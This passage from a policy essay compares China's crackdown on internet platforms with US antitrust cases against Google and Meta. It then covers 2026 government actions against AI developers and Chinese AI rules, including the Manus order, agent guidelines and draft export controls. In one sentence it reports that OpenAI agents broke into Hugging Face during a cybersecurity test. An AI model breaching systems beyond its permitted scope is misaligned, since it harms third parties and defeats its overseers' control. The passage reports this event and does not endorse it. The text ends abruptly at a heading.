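The state punished companies in fields such as shopping, tutoring and games while it promoted different ones. The five-year plan of March 2021 promised more money for research and sought breakthroughs in seven fields, including space exploration, brain science and quantum information.

This difference limits what we can infer about strategic companies. A government that readily disciplines companies it considers expendable, but never those it considers vital, could fine and restructure many consumer companies. So could a government willing to discipline any company. To tell the two apart, we would need to know how each treated a successful strategic company that caused comparable harm, and the crackdown offers no clear example.

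Tsinghua Unigroup, once the country's semiconductor champion, is the nearest candidate for a strategic company that the state disciplined. It collapsed in 2021 under multibillion-dollar debts after years of state financing and political support. This shows that the government would let a strategic company fail once it had stopped producing results. But a government gives up much less by letting a failing company collapse than by restraining a successful one.

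A good reply to the selection objection is that Alibaba and Tencent were national champions too. The state had shielded them from foreign competitors, and in 2017 the science ministry chose both, along with Baidu and the speech-recognition company iFlytek, to lead national AI projects. Strategic status therefore did not guarantee a company's safety, because the leaders could change their minds about what they needed from it.

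The reply is strong against the claim that the state punished only companies it had never valued, but weaker on whether the state would act against a company it still considered strategic. By 2020 China's leaders had spent two years worrying about dependence on foreign chips, which consumer apps did nothing to reduce. SAMR also aimed its order at Alibaba's marketplaces and left the company's cloud computing and chip design alone, so the state could have valued Alibaba as a champion in those businesses while treating its marketplaces as expendable.

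Official treatment of the platforms after the crackdown fits this interpretation, since the companies regained favour partly by doing the work the leaders wanted. In May 2022 Vice-Premier Liu He said China would encourage the platforms to join major national science and technology projects, according to China Daily's *Support welcomed for platform economy*. In July 2023 the state planning agency praised several technology giants for their contributions to chips and renewable energy, as the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada noted.

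### From reassurance to a new law

The easing began at an urgent committee meeting on 16 March 2022, which Liu He called in response to falling share prices and rapidly worsening growth forecasts, according to Levine and Li (2022) in *China Scrambles for Firmer Economic Policy Ground*. The committee told ministries to complete the rectification of large platform companies "as soon as possible". It also wanted regulation to be "standard, transparent, and predictable", according to the State Council's English text.

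Shares in Alibaba and Tencent rose by more than 20% (Fortune, *Beijing’s pledge to ‘boost the economy’ acknowledged investors’ top concerns*, 2022). The rise does not measure how much the crackdown had depressed them, because the committee also promised to support growth, reduce property-market risks and stabilise Hong Kong's markets. On 29 April the Politburo repeated that platform companies should develop in a healthy way.

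Individual companies waited much longer for relief. The CAC fined Didi four months after the March meeting and did not let it sign up new users until January 2023. In July 2023 the PBoC fined Ant. It also fined Tenpay, Tencent's payment business, about RMB3 billion for 11 kinds of violation. It penalised the state-backed Postal Savings Bank and the insurer PICC too, so private companies were not the only targets. Five days later Premier Li Qiang met platform companies and voiced support for them.

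In November 2024 the government again praised the industry while making new demands of it. Zuo's *Support or regulate?* reported that the premier and *People's Daily* voiced support as rules on algorithms tightened. Caixin's *Tightening the Rule Book to Make China's Internet Platforms Fairer* (2025) described a new phase of regulation, focused less on stopping the platforms' expansion and more on transparent algorithms and the balance of power between platforms, suppliers and users.

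Xi Jinping met private entrepreneurs in Beijing on 17 February 2025. Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, sat in the front row but did not speak. Other guests included Tencent's Pony Ma, Huawei's Ren Zhengfei and the founders of the robot maker Unitree and the AI developer DeepSeek. Jack Ma's presence signalled to officials and investors that he was acceptable again, but it gave no company an enforceable right.

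The Private Economy Promotion Law, in force since 20 May 2025, contains more definite promises. It entitles private companies to the same treatment as state ones and forbids officials to impose fines or fees without a legal basis. This could help a small company against a greedy local government. It would have done less for Ant, Alibaba or Didi, because the authorities cited a legal basis for acting against each of them, and the Party still directs the courts that would hear a challenge.

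### Regulation in 2025 and 2026

SAMR kept writing rules for platforms while China's leaders courted entrepreneurs. A week after the new law took effect, China Daily's *Smoother platform economy planned* (2025) reported a 28-article draft guideline on the commissions and fees that platforms charge merchants. SAMR also summoned JD.com, Meituan and the delivery company Ele.me in May and July 2025 over how they were competing for customers (Global Neighbours).

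Enforcement increased in 2026. In February SAMR summoned seven platform operators, including Alibaba and Tencent, about their promotions. CMS's *China regulatory update* suggests that the meeting concerned the cash gifts companies were using to advertise AI products before the Chinese New Year. In April SAMR fined seven platforms a combined RMB3.6 billion (about US$500 million) for failing to check food sellers properly (Cheng, 2026, *Pinduoduo, Meituan, JD among firms fined over 'ghost kitchen' violations*).

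Chen (2026), in *'Not a crackdown'*, counted at least four regulatory announcements on one day in June. Investors were nervous, but the economist Zhu Tian denied that this was a second crackdown, and other observers saw a shift towards "defending market order". That month's food-delivery rules support this view. SAMR first studied the industry and found that platforms were using their capital to buy market share and pressing merchants to help pay for discounts. It then published ten draft rules on subsidies and gave the public until 17 July to comment (Yin, 2026, *New rules worked out to tighten scrutiny of food delivery platforms*).

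The largest case of the year was against the travel company Trip.com. SAMR found that Trip.com had used search traffic, platform rules and technical tools to make certain hotels deal only with it and offer it the lowest price online. Xinhua's *Antitrust penalty on travel giant underscores China's push for healthier platform economy* (2026) put the total penalty at RMB5.179 billion. SAMR also ordered Trip.com to repay RMB122 million it had taken from hotels' reserve funds.

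| Company and year | Fine as share of domestic sales | Confiscated gains |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 2021 | 4% | None |
| Meituan, 2021 | About 3% | None |
| Trip.com, 2026 | 7.5% | RMB1.658 billion |

The 7.5% rate, given by Travolution's *China fines Trip.com Group 5.2BN Yuan for hotel-booking monopoly*, is the highest so far in a Chinese monopoly case against a platform. MLex's *Trip.com stripped of illegal gains in China's landmark platform penalty* (2026) reports that Trip.com is also the first online platform SAMR has forced to give up illegal gains in an antitrust case. SAMR was therefore punishing this kind of conduct more severely than in 2021. Trip.com's contracts did not always mention exclusivity, as Slaughter and May point out, so SAMR had to examine how the company's systems treated hotels in practice.

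In September 2026 SAMR's Beijing branch opened investigations into units of Meituan and Alibaba and into two other travel platforms (The Straits Times' *China investigates Meituan and Alibaba units for suspected antitrust violations* (2026)). The investigations concern hotel and travel booking and have not yet produced a decision, so they do not prove that Alibaba or Meituan returned to the conduct SAMR punished in 2021.

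The government is still steering companies towards the technologies it favours. A plan that seven ministries issued in June 2026 would guide platforms to strengthen their AI work and make their algorithms more transparent (Xinhua's *China unveils action plan on coordinated development of platform enterprises* (2026)). At a press conference on 2 December, SAMR officials promised action against platforms that use data and algorithms to restrict competition. They also announced faster reviews for mergers in chips, robots with AI, biomanufacturing, new batteries and commercial space, as Xinhua's *“十五五”时期反垄断监管着力点明确* (2026) reported. The competition authority therefore openly treats strategic industries differently, although a faster review does not exempt a company from the law.

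### Economic pain or aims achieved

The signal of March 2022 suggests that economic pain forced the leaders to ease the campaign. If they had eased it because it had worked, we would expect regulators to have released each company as it complied, whatever the stock market was doing. Instead, the leaders gave a general signal at a bad moment for the economy, with important cases unfinished. The CAC had not yet fined Didi, Ant had 16 months of rectification ahead of it, and Alibaba owed SAMR two more annual reports.

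Economic pain seems to have ended the rush of new measures and the threatening tone, but the main rules remained. The lending rule, the data laws and the limits on children's gaming all survived. Regulators also finished their open cases after the signal that the crackdown would ease, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) fined Didi close to the legal maximum.

The leaders also continued the crackdown for more than five months after the third quarter of 2021, by which time shareholders had lost RMB5 trillion. The economy could absorb the damage more easily then, since official figures put growth at over 8% for 2021 and about 3% for 2022. The leaders eased the crackdown after lockdowns, the property slump and the war in Ukraine had added to the losses. A government's willingness to restrain its leading companies may therefore depend less on the losses it causes than on the other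 problems it faces at the time.

The 2026 cases complicate this account, because the economy was slowing again and SAMR still imposed its highest penalty rate on a platform. Officials had come to see some of the platforms' conduct as part of the economic problem. High commissions and forced discounts squeeze the hotels, restaurants and shops that the government wants to help, so enforcement could now look like support for growth. It also cost much less than the earlier campaign. Trip.com's whole penalty was about a thousandth of the market value that internet companies lost in the third quarter of 2021.

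The government is therefore most persistent with measures that do the economy little harm or that it believes will help. When a measure alarms investors across a whole industry, as the gaming draft of December 2023 did, officials may withdraw it within weeks. A company can expect a specific rule to outlast a campaign, but it may escape the harshest measures if it holds out until the economy weakens.

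## How democratic governments restrain their own large firms

A large American company can hold off the government for years in court. The US Department of Justice sued Google on 20 October 2020, four days before Jack Ma's speech in Shanghai and two weeks before Ant's listing was halted. Ant finished its rectification in July 2023, while Google was still appealing in late 2026.

### Google's payments for search

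The U.S. Department of Justice and 11 states accused Google of breaking Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the American law against monopolisation. The law allows a company to hold a monopoly it won with a better product, but not to keep it by shutting competitors out. The Department's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) summarises the findings of the trial judge, Amit Mehta. By 2020 Google was handling nearly 90% of American searches, while Microsoft's Bing, in second place, had 6%.

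Most people use whichever search engine their phone or browser opens with. Google paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile networks a share of its advertising revenue to be the only default. In 2021 these payments came to US$26.3 billion, almost four times all its other search costs combined. Apple alone received an estimated US$20 billion in 2022 (Vaheesan, 2026, *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*). Apple asked in 2009 and again in 2012 to be able to choose another default while keeping its share of the revenue, and Google refused.

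Google's default agreements closed off about half of the search market to competitors. A search engine improves by recording what people search for and which results they click, so a company with more users can return better results, which attract still more users. It also earns more from advertising and can pay more for the next round of defaults. A competitor without the defaults is short of users, data and money. Alibaba's exclusive contracts had similarly kept well-known brands off rival marketplaces, although Alibaba relied more on threats and Google on payments.

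### Five years from complaint to judgment

Most of the dates below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) and *USA v. GOOGLE (Decision-Opinion)*, a case summary by the newsletter aicounsel. The Department's brief gives the date of the final judgment. The dates of the appeals come from Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026) and *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026).

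| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October 2020 | The Justice Department and 11 states sue Google |
| December 2020 | Another 38 states and territories file a similar case, which the court later joins to the first |
| 12 September to 16 November 2023 | Trial on whether Google broke the law |
| 5 August 2024 | Mehta rules that Google illegally maintained monopolies in search and in search text advertising |
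| April and May 2025 | Hearing on remedies |
| 2 September 2025 | Mehta rejects a break-up and orders milder remedies |
| 5 December 2025 | Final judgment |
| 16 January 2026 | Google appeals |
| 3 February 2026 | The Department and the states appeal |

SAMR fined Alibaba 107 days after announcing its investigation. The American court took 1,385 days from the start of the lawsuit to decide that Google had broken the law, and another 393 to choose the remedies. The true gap is wider, because the American count leaves out the investigation before the lawsuit.

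Evidence against Google was also harder to get than evidence against Alibaba. SAMR could rely on Alibaba's internal messages. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Google systematically destroyed employees' messages and continued for several years after it was legally required to keep them. It also trained staff not to create "bad" evidence that regulators might use.

The U.S. case against Google is stronger evidence of lasting government resolve than China's crackdown. The first Trump administration filed the case, the Biden administration took it to trial, and the second Trump administration argued for the remedies. By then 49 states had joined, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Wins Significant Remedies Against Google*. China's leaders signalled an easing of their crackdown sixteen months after halting Ant's listing.

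### A remedy short of a break-up

The Department wanted Google to sell Chrome, the browser Americans use for about 20% of their searches. It also asked for several other measures, and Mehta refused or narrowed most of them.

| Measure | Mehta's decision |
|---|---|
| Sale of Chrome | Refused |
| Sale of the Android operating system if competition had not recovered after five years | Refused |
| Ban on nearly all search payments to phone makers, networks and browser developers | Refused, but Google may pay for a default only in contracts of a year or less that do not require exclusivity |
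| Screens on which users choose a search engine | Refused |
| Access for competitors to Google's data | Ordered for some of the search index and some records of what users click |
| Supply of Google's results and text advertisements to competitors | Ordered for five years, covering at most 40% of a competitor's queries in the first year |

The order runs for six years, includes no fine, and also covers Google's AI app, Gemini. A committee of technical experts will help enforce it.

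Mehta applied a test from the government's earlier case against Microsoft, under which a more drastic remedy needs stronger proof that the illegal conduct caused the monopoly. Google's payments had contributed significantly to its dominance, but so had good search results, steady innovation and a strong brand, all of them lawful. He therefore found the link too weak to justify forcing Google to sell Chrome. The Congressional Research Service lists three further reasons. The Department had not proved that milder remedies would fail, most of Chrome's users live outside the United States, and a sale would be "incredibly messy and highly risky" because Chrome depends on Google's engineers and systems.

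The decision on payments is harder to defend. Mehta accepted that banning them could stimulate competition, and that without a ban, phone makers would tend to stay with Google because it could pay them more. But a ban might cost those companies revenue, which could raise phone prices, reduce innovation or endanger the smaller browser developers. Mehta could not predict this with any certainty, but thought the risk was reason enough to refuse. He kept the option of reconsidering if competition did not recover.

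The U.S. Department of Justice calls this a legal error, arguing that a court must first determine which remedies would restore competition and may weigh side effects only when choosing among them. If the appeals court agrees, it could send the question back to Mehta. The Department is no longer asking the court to make Google sell Chrome. Google wants the whole verdict overturned and argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

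The Justice Department and Google both asked the D.C. Circuit to hear the search appeal as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They disagree about what the existing order requires. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports Google's complaint that the Department is demanding measures the court never intended.

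Judge Mehta's concern for a successful company's business partners resembles the reluctance that states are said to show in disciplining their leading firms, but the government had asked for more than he ordered. Mehta also had to give written reasons, which the Justice Department can challenge in a higher court.

### The advertising and Meta cases

The Justice Department and eight states brought a second case against Google in January 2023, over the tools that place advertisements on websites. In April 2025 another judge, Leonie Brinkema, ruled that Google had forced publishers to use its software for managing advertising space. Publishers who refused lost access to Google's advertising exchange, which they needed. But in a ruling released in September 2026, she declined to make Google sell either the software or the exchange. She did order Google to open up its advertising technology, according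 to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

Vaheesan of the Open Markets Institute, an advocacy group that filed briefs supporting the government in both Google cases, argues that the two judges left Google with the means it had used to break the law. On this view, Apple and Samsung would manage well enough without Google's money. The argument is somewhat persuasive against the refusal to ban payments. It is weaker against the refusal to order the sale of Chrome, because Google's illegal contracts had not closed Chrome to competitors.

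The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, sued Facebook, now called Meta, in December 2020. It accused the company of keeping a monopoly in social networking by buying Instagram and WhatsApp, and wanted to undo both purchases. The FTC lost in November 2025, when Judge James Boasberg ruled that it had not proved Meta still held a monopoly, because TikTok and YouTube now competed for the same users.

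Delay helped to decide the FTC's case, since the market the agency described in 2020 had changed by the time of the trial. Delay also affected Google's remedy. Mehta thought continued payments "more palatable" in 2025 than a year earlier, because AI companies had become better placed to compete with Google than existing search engines were. The Department instead fears that Google will use its monopoly profits to block those AI companies before the courts have finished.

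American agencies have failed in all three of their attempts to break up a large technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Trials of Amazon and Apple are still to come. Administrations of both parties asked for severe measures against some of the country's most valuable companies, but judges refused to order them, so the record is better evidence of the government's willingness to restrain large firms than of its success.

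European cases provide little evidence about whether democratic governments will restrain their own large firms. The European Union has fined Google, Apple and Meta billions of euros in total, but all three are American, so European governments gave up little of their own growth or prestige. The fines may even have helped European competitors. A better test would be a severe penalty on a company such as ASML, the Dutch manufacturer of chipmaking machines, whose success European governments count as their own.

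### How investors reacted to investigations

Huang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Antitrust Events on Firm Market Value*, used an event study of daily share prices in Hong Kong and the United States to compare how investors in Chinese and American internet platforms responded to antitrust cases between 2010 and 2022. Platforms lost significant market value when Chinese authorities opened an investigation into them and regained some when the case ended. American and European cases had only minor effects on the market value of American platforms.

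Shan Zhao estimated Alibaba's abnormal return at −8.5% over seven days. That is close to the mildest of the estimates by Khoo and colleagues, so the two studies broadly agree about Alibaba.

Huang and colleagues report that when a firm came under investigation, its competitors gained value. Zhao says the same in a magazine summary, but gives the change for Alibaba's competitors JD.com, Pinduoduo and the discount retailer Vipshop as −12%. The minus sign is probably a misprint, since the summary also describes a chart in which their share prices rise.

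Even with the sign corrected, a general gain of 12% is doubtful. Khoo and colleagues found a mixed reaction among competitors. The Los Angeles Times article *Alibaba antitrust probe causes concern on what’s next for Chinese tech* (2020) reported that Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and JD.com together lost nearly US$200 billion in Hong Kong in the first two trading sessions. The results may be compatible, because abnormal returns exclude general market movements and a seven-day window gives shares time to recover. Some of Alibaba's competitors probably benefited, but how much is uncertain.

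Zhao attributes the weak American reaction to long proceedings with uncertain outcomes. To illustrate, suppose an adverse decision would cost any company 10% of its value, and investors discount future losses by 10% a year. The probabilities and delays in this example are invented.

| | Fast regulator | Slow court |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an adverse decision | 90% | 30% |
| Delay | Four months | Five years |
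| Expected loss when the case opens | 0.9 × 10% ÷ 1.1^(1/3) ≈ 8.7% | 0.3 × 10% ÷ 1.1^5 ≈ 1.9% |

The same penalty produces a first-day loss more than four times as large under the fast regulator. This also resolves the apparent contradiction between the two studies, which attribute both a large fall in China and a small one in America to uncertainty. Investors in Alibaba could be fairly sure that a penalty was coming soon but did not know how bad it would be, while investors in an American platform doubted that one would come at all.

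The very small effect may have other explanations. News of an American investigation may leak long before the official announcement, so investors learn little from the announcement. Khoo and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which European and American companies typically lost value when investigators raided them or announced a case, so the small effect may be limited to a few huge platforms with many lines of business.

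The fine was also a smaller share of the total loss in China, at most 4.2% for Alibaba, compared with 16% in the European cases and 13% in the American ones that Khoo and colleagues cite.

These share prices reflect what investors believe an authority can do and how soon, but they do not measure its willingness to act. They also indicate how much economic damage a government risks by enforcing the law. If opening a case against an American platform barely moves its share price, the government can sue without alarming investors. The Google case is persuasive evidence of American officials' persistence, but a weaker test of whether they would accept economic damage to discipline a leading firm.

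### Credibility and agility

PTC's *The Antitrust Crackdown on Big Tech*, a set of conference slides, rates American antitrust enforcement high on credibility and low on agility, Chinese enforcement low on credibility and high on agility, and the European Union's in between on both. The slides suggest that a system may have to give up some credibility to gain agility, or the reverse. The cases of Alibaba, Didi and Google illustrate most of the differences.

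| | Chinese regulators | American antitrust courts |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 107 days for Alibaba, and two days from the start of Didi's review to the removal of its main app | Nearly four years to a finding against Google |
| Stated reasons | Detailed for Alibaba, partly secret for Didi | About 500 pages in two published opinions |
| Appeal | Available in law, but neither company used it | Both sides have appealed |
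| Lobbying | Mostly private reports and contacts | Public briefs from named parties, besides private lobbying |
| Reversal | Officials can lift or drop a measure when they choose | The order binds Google for six years unless a court changes it |
| Typical error | Acting late and then too harshly | Acting late and then too mildly |

China's speed comes from its regulators, not its courts. JD.com sued Alibaba separately over its "choose one of two" policy, in a dispute going back to 2013. Yicai's *Chinese Antitrust Litigation and Enforcement in the Wake of JD.com v. Alibaba* (2024) reports that the Beijing High Court awarded JD.com RMB1 billion (US$140 million) at the end of 2023, more than two and a half years after SAMR punished the same practice. A Chinese company that relies on the courts may wait longer than the American government did for its ruling on Google.

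Firms lobby in both China and the United States, but in American courts much of the lobbying is public. Alibaba and Tencent lobbied China's leaders in private over the E-Commerce Law. In the Google appeal, Apple, Samsung, Mozilla, Microsoft and OpenAI all filed briefs, as did dozens of economists, and anyone can read their arguments and consider what they stand to gain. Even Apple has to follow the court's timetable, and it missed the deadline when it tried to join the remedies phase as a party.

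The American and Chinese systems look more alike on new laws than on enforcement. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have barred the largest platforms from favouring their own products. Members introduced versions of it in two successive Congresses, but none passed. A stricter bill would have stopped a platform from owning any business that competes with its users. According to the Congressional Research Service, the main objections to the first bill were that it would deter innovation and make it harder for platforms to protect security and privacy. Chinese internet companies had used a similar argument to win a softer E-Commerce Law.

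A president can influence an antitrust case by choosing whether to bring, settle or appeal it, but cannot cancel a judgment. Chinese officials have more freedom to change their minds, as the games regulator did over its draft spending limits, so they can correct a mistake quickly.

The Meta case shows how an independent court can catch a regulator's error. A judge heard Meta's evidence and rejected the FTC's definition of the market. SAMR's definition of Alibaba's market may well have been right, but no court tested it. The American courts' caution can also hurt competitors. Google kept its defaults for years after the government sued, and if Mehta was wrong about the payments, competitors will have lost more years by the time a higher court says so.

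### Acting quickly against AI developers

The American government can act much faster when it does not need an antitrust verdict. In 2026 the federal government and California acted against two of the country's leading AI developers, OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (maker of Claude). Some of these actions followed the same slow process as Google's case, while others took effect within days.

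Lawsuits are one of the slower ways democratic governments restrain large firms. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so the state is suing a company that brings it jobs, taxes and prestige. A US state can also act without Washington's approval, whereas a Chinese province could hardly pursue a national champion against the leadership's wishes.

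The FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, and confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed both companies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. As with Google, it may take years to learn whether either case changes what the companies do.

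The Commerce Department acted much faster on 12 June 2026, when it used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned 19 days later, on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) discusses the forced withdrawal alongside an executive order of the same month, which asked developers to give the government access to their best models for up to 30 days before release. The order described the arrangement as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but the article argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

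OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Such a request works much like a Chinese regulatory interview, in that the company can refuse in theory but has just seen what happened to a competitor. The government's reasons were no easier to examine than the CAC's in the Didi case. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information on how the arrangement worked, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

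The June action therefore weakens the contrast in speed and stated reasons. It also comes closer than anything in the Chinese crackdown to testing whether a state will discipline a successful strategic company, since the American government regards leadership in AI as a national goal. But the withdrawal lasted less than three weeks, so Anthropic and the government probably both lost little, whereas Didi could not sign up new users for 18 months.

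The courts played a larger role in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The company had asked for assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from defence work.

The US government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts. In August a federal court in California held that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*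 (2026) explains. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling against the company still stood in mid-November.

This dispute is weak evidence that a government would restrain an AI developer to protect the public, because it was the company that wanted the limits. It more closely resembles the Ant and Didi cases under the political explanation, in which a company came under pressure after defying officials. If the California court was right about the motive, an American administration also used its powers over a supplier to punish criticism.

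Didi accepted its fine in China without a challenge, but Anthropic sued. It won once, lost once and went on arguing, and one of the three appeal judges sided with it. Its lawyers could do this because they had months. A measure that lasts 19 days will usually end before a court can rule on it fully, so a company facing one needs an emergency order or has to negotiate with the officials who imposed it.

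## What the crackdown implies for frontier AI developers

Chinese officials have acted against AI developers many times since 2023. They have vetted chatbots before release, undone a foreign takeover and begun to register exports of AI technology. But there is no public record of officials telling a lab to stop or delay training a model because it might be dangerous. Whether the 2020–2022 crackdown makes such an order more likely depends on how closely an AI lab resembles Ant, Alibaba or Didi, and on what officials would be trying to prevent.

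### Vetting chatbots before release

The CAC's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before opening the service to the Chinese public. The rules do not cover research and development that a company does not offer to the public, so a lab can train a model of any size without applying to the CAC.

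This gives the CAC an earlier say than it had over Didi. But according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Chinese authorities still concentrate on content rules and politically sensitive topics rather than on catastrophic misuse or loss of human control. The report also says that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority of their own.

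Zhang Linghan, a law professor in China who heads a university institute on AI governance, said in an interview summarised by Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI that the rules do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find dangerous behaviour. She said the rules depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

### Manus

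Manus, an AI agent developed in China, attracted wide attention in the spring of 2025. That May its parent company, Butterfly Effect, raised US$75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark. It then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and re-incorporated in Singapore, which let it avoid American limits on investing in Chinese AI, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026).

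In December 2025 Meta announced that it would buy Manus for US$2 billion to US$2.5 billion. Rong (2026) reports in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* that several Chinese ministries began investigating the deal within two weeks. In April 2026 the state planning agency's office for reviewing foreign investment prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. In August Manus announced that it was independent again.

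The Manus case shows how far the government's power over an AI company extends, since Manus had already moved its headquarters and core staff abroad. It is weaker evidence that the state will accept a loss. The cancelled sale would have paid the company's founders and investors, so they took most of the direct loss. The state may lose later if investors become less willing to back Chinese start-ups that might want a foreign buyer.

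The authorities have since tried to stop other companies from following Manus. Three people told Reuters that officials had opened investigations into other AI start-ups that had moved abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The newspaper also carried a report that China had extended travel curbs to top AI staff at private companies. New State Council rules on overseas investment took effect on 1 July 2026.

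### Rules for agents

In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. Developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper actions, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The guidelines are the measure closest to the concerns of AI safety researchers, though they cover how companies manage agents, not whether companies may build them.

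Rules on humanlike AI had a more visible effect. The CAC introduced them in April, and they came into force on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a human personality to maintain an emotional relationship with the user, but not customer-service bots or workplace assistants. According to Rong, the rules ban virtual romance for under-18s and require services to remind adults every two hours that they are not talking to a person.

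Tencent removed a feature for custom agents in June, and users protested over lost chat histories. ByteDance's Doubao shut down its agent feature on 15 July, calling the change a product adjustment. Alibaba's Qwen disabled humanlike and user-made agents on 10 July and its other agent functions five days later, according to China Money Network's *China's New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026).

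Three of China's largest technology companies gave up a product feature, custom agents, before the rules applied, just as Tencent had acted early on children's gaming in August 2021. They appear to have gone further than they had to, because many custom agents have nothing to do with companionship. The chatbots stayed in service, so the episode is weak evidence of how the companies or the government would respond to a rule that threatened a main product.

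### The October export draft

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the list of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. They gave the public until 15 November to comment and ordered exporters to register any transfer of the listed technologies from the day of publication until the final list takes effect (Ministry of Commerce, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026).

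Rong sets out the thresholds. A large model's core technology would need a licence if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- it took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to compute;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training;
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

The draft sets separate thresholds for agents, chip designs and clusters of 10,000 or more AI chips. It would ban exports of models trained on the country's "core data", of high-performance agents built for defence or critical infrastructure, and of technology for generating malicious code with AI.

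The main exemption is for technology that is already public. Several leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters and run them. According to Rong, the draft would exempt four of them as public technology.

| Model and developer | Threshold it meets | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Over 2 trillion parameters | Open version exempt |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | Over 2 trillion parameters | Open version exempt |
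| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | Top-ten ranking, with 1.6 trillion parameters | Exempt, because it is open |
| ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | Over 2 trillion parameters | Not exempt, because it is closed |

A Commerce Ministry spokesperson told reporters in answers published the same day that new open-source releases would get automatic licences. Foreign customers could keep using restricted models through apps, websites or an API. A company would need a licence to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but would get it automatically in lower-risk cases, such as installing the model on its own overseas cloud.

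The spokesperson said the AI controls were meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, and also to encourage open development. These aims conflict, because a developer can add filters to a model on its own servers, monitor its customers and withdraw the model if something goes wrong, but can do none of this once other people have downloaded the parameters. The draft makes open release the easiest way to send a large model abroad, whereas open release would face the strictest checks if the main aim were to contain dangerous capabilities. The ban on exporting malicious-code technology fits the safety aim much better.

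The ministries also treated the companies far more gently than the financial regulators had treated Ant. The spokesperson said the ministries had consulted major companies beforehand, and The Straits Times had reported meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai in the weeks before July. DeepSeek and another start-up, MiniMax, had completed registration by 22 October, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes an account linked to the state broadcaster as saying AI companies could continue their commercial work "as usual".

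### What the measures were for

Sorted by aim, the measures restrict AI companies mostly for reasons other than the danger of the models themselves.

| Measure | Main aim | Demand on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of public AI services, 2023 | Controlling content | Pass an assessment before launch |
| Reported travel curbs on AI staff | Keeping technology in China | Keep key people in the country |
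| Manus order, April 2026 | Keeping technology in China | Cancel the sale to Meta |
| Agent guidelines, May 2026 | Preventing dangerous behaviour | Be able to detect and stop an agent's improper actions |
| Rules on humanlike AI, July 2026 | Protecting users | Limit emotional companionship services |
| Draft export controls, October 2026 | Keeping technology in China, and partly preventing misuse | Register transfers now and seek licences later |

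A safety order could still come through one of these channels. The CAC could refuse to register a model because it helps with cyberattacks, just as it can refuse one that breaks its content rules. So far the known cases concern the transfer of technology and the content users see.

### Delays without an official order

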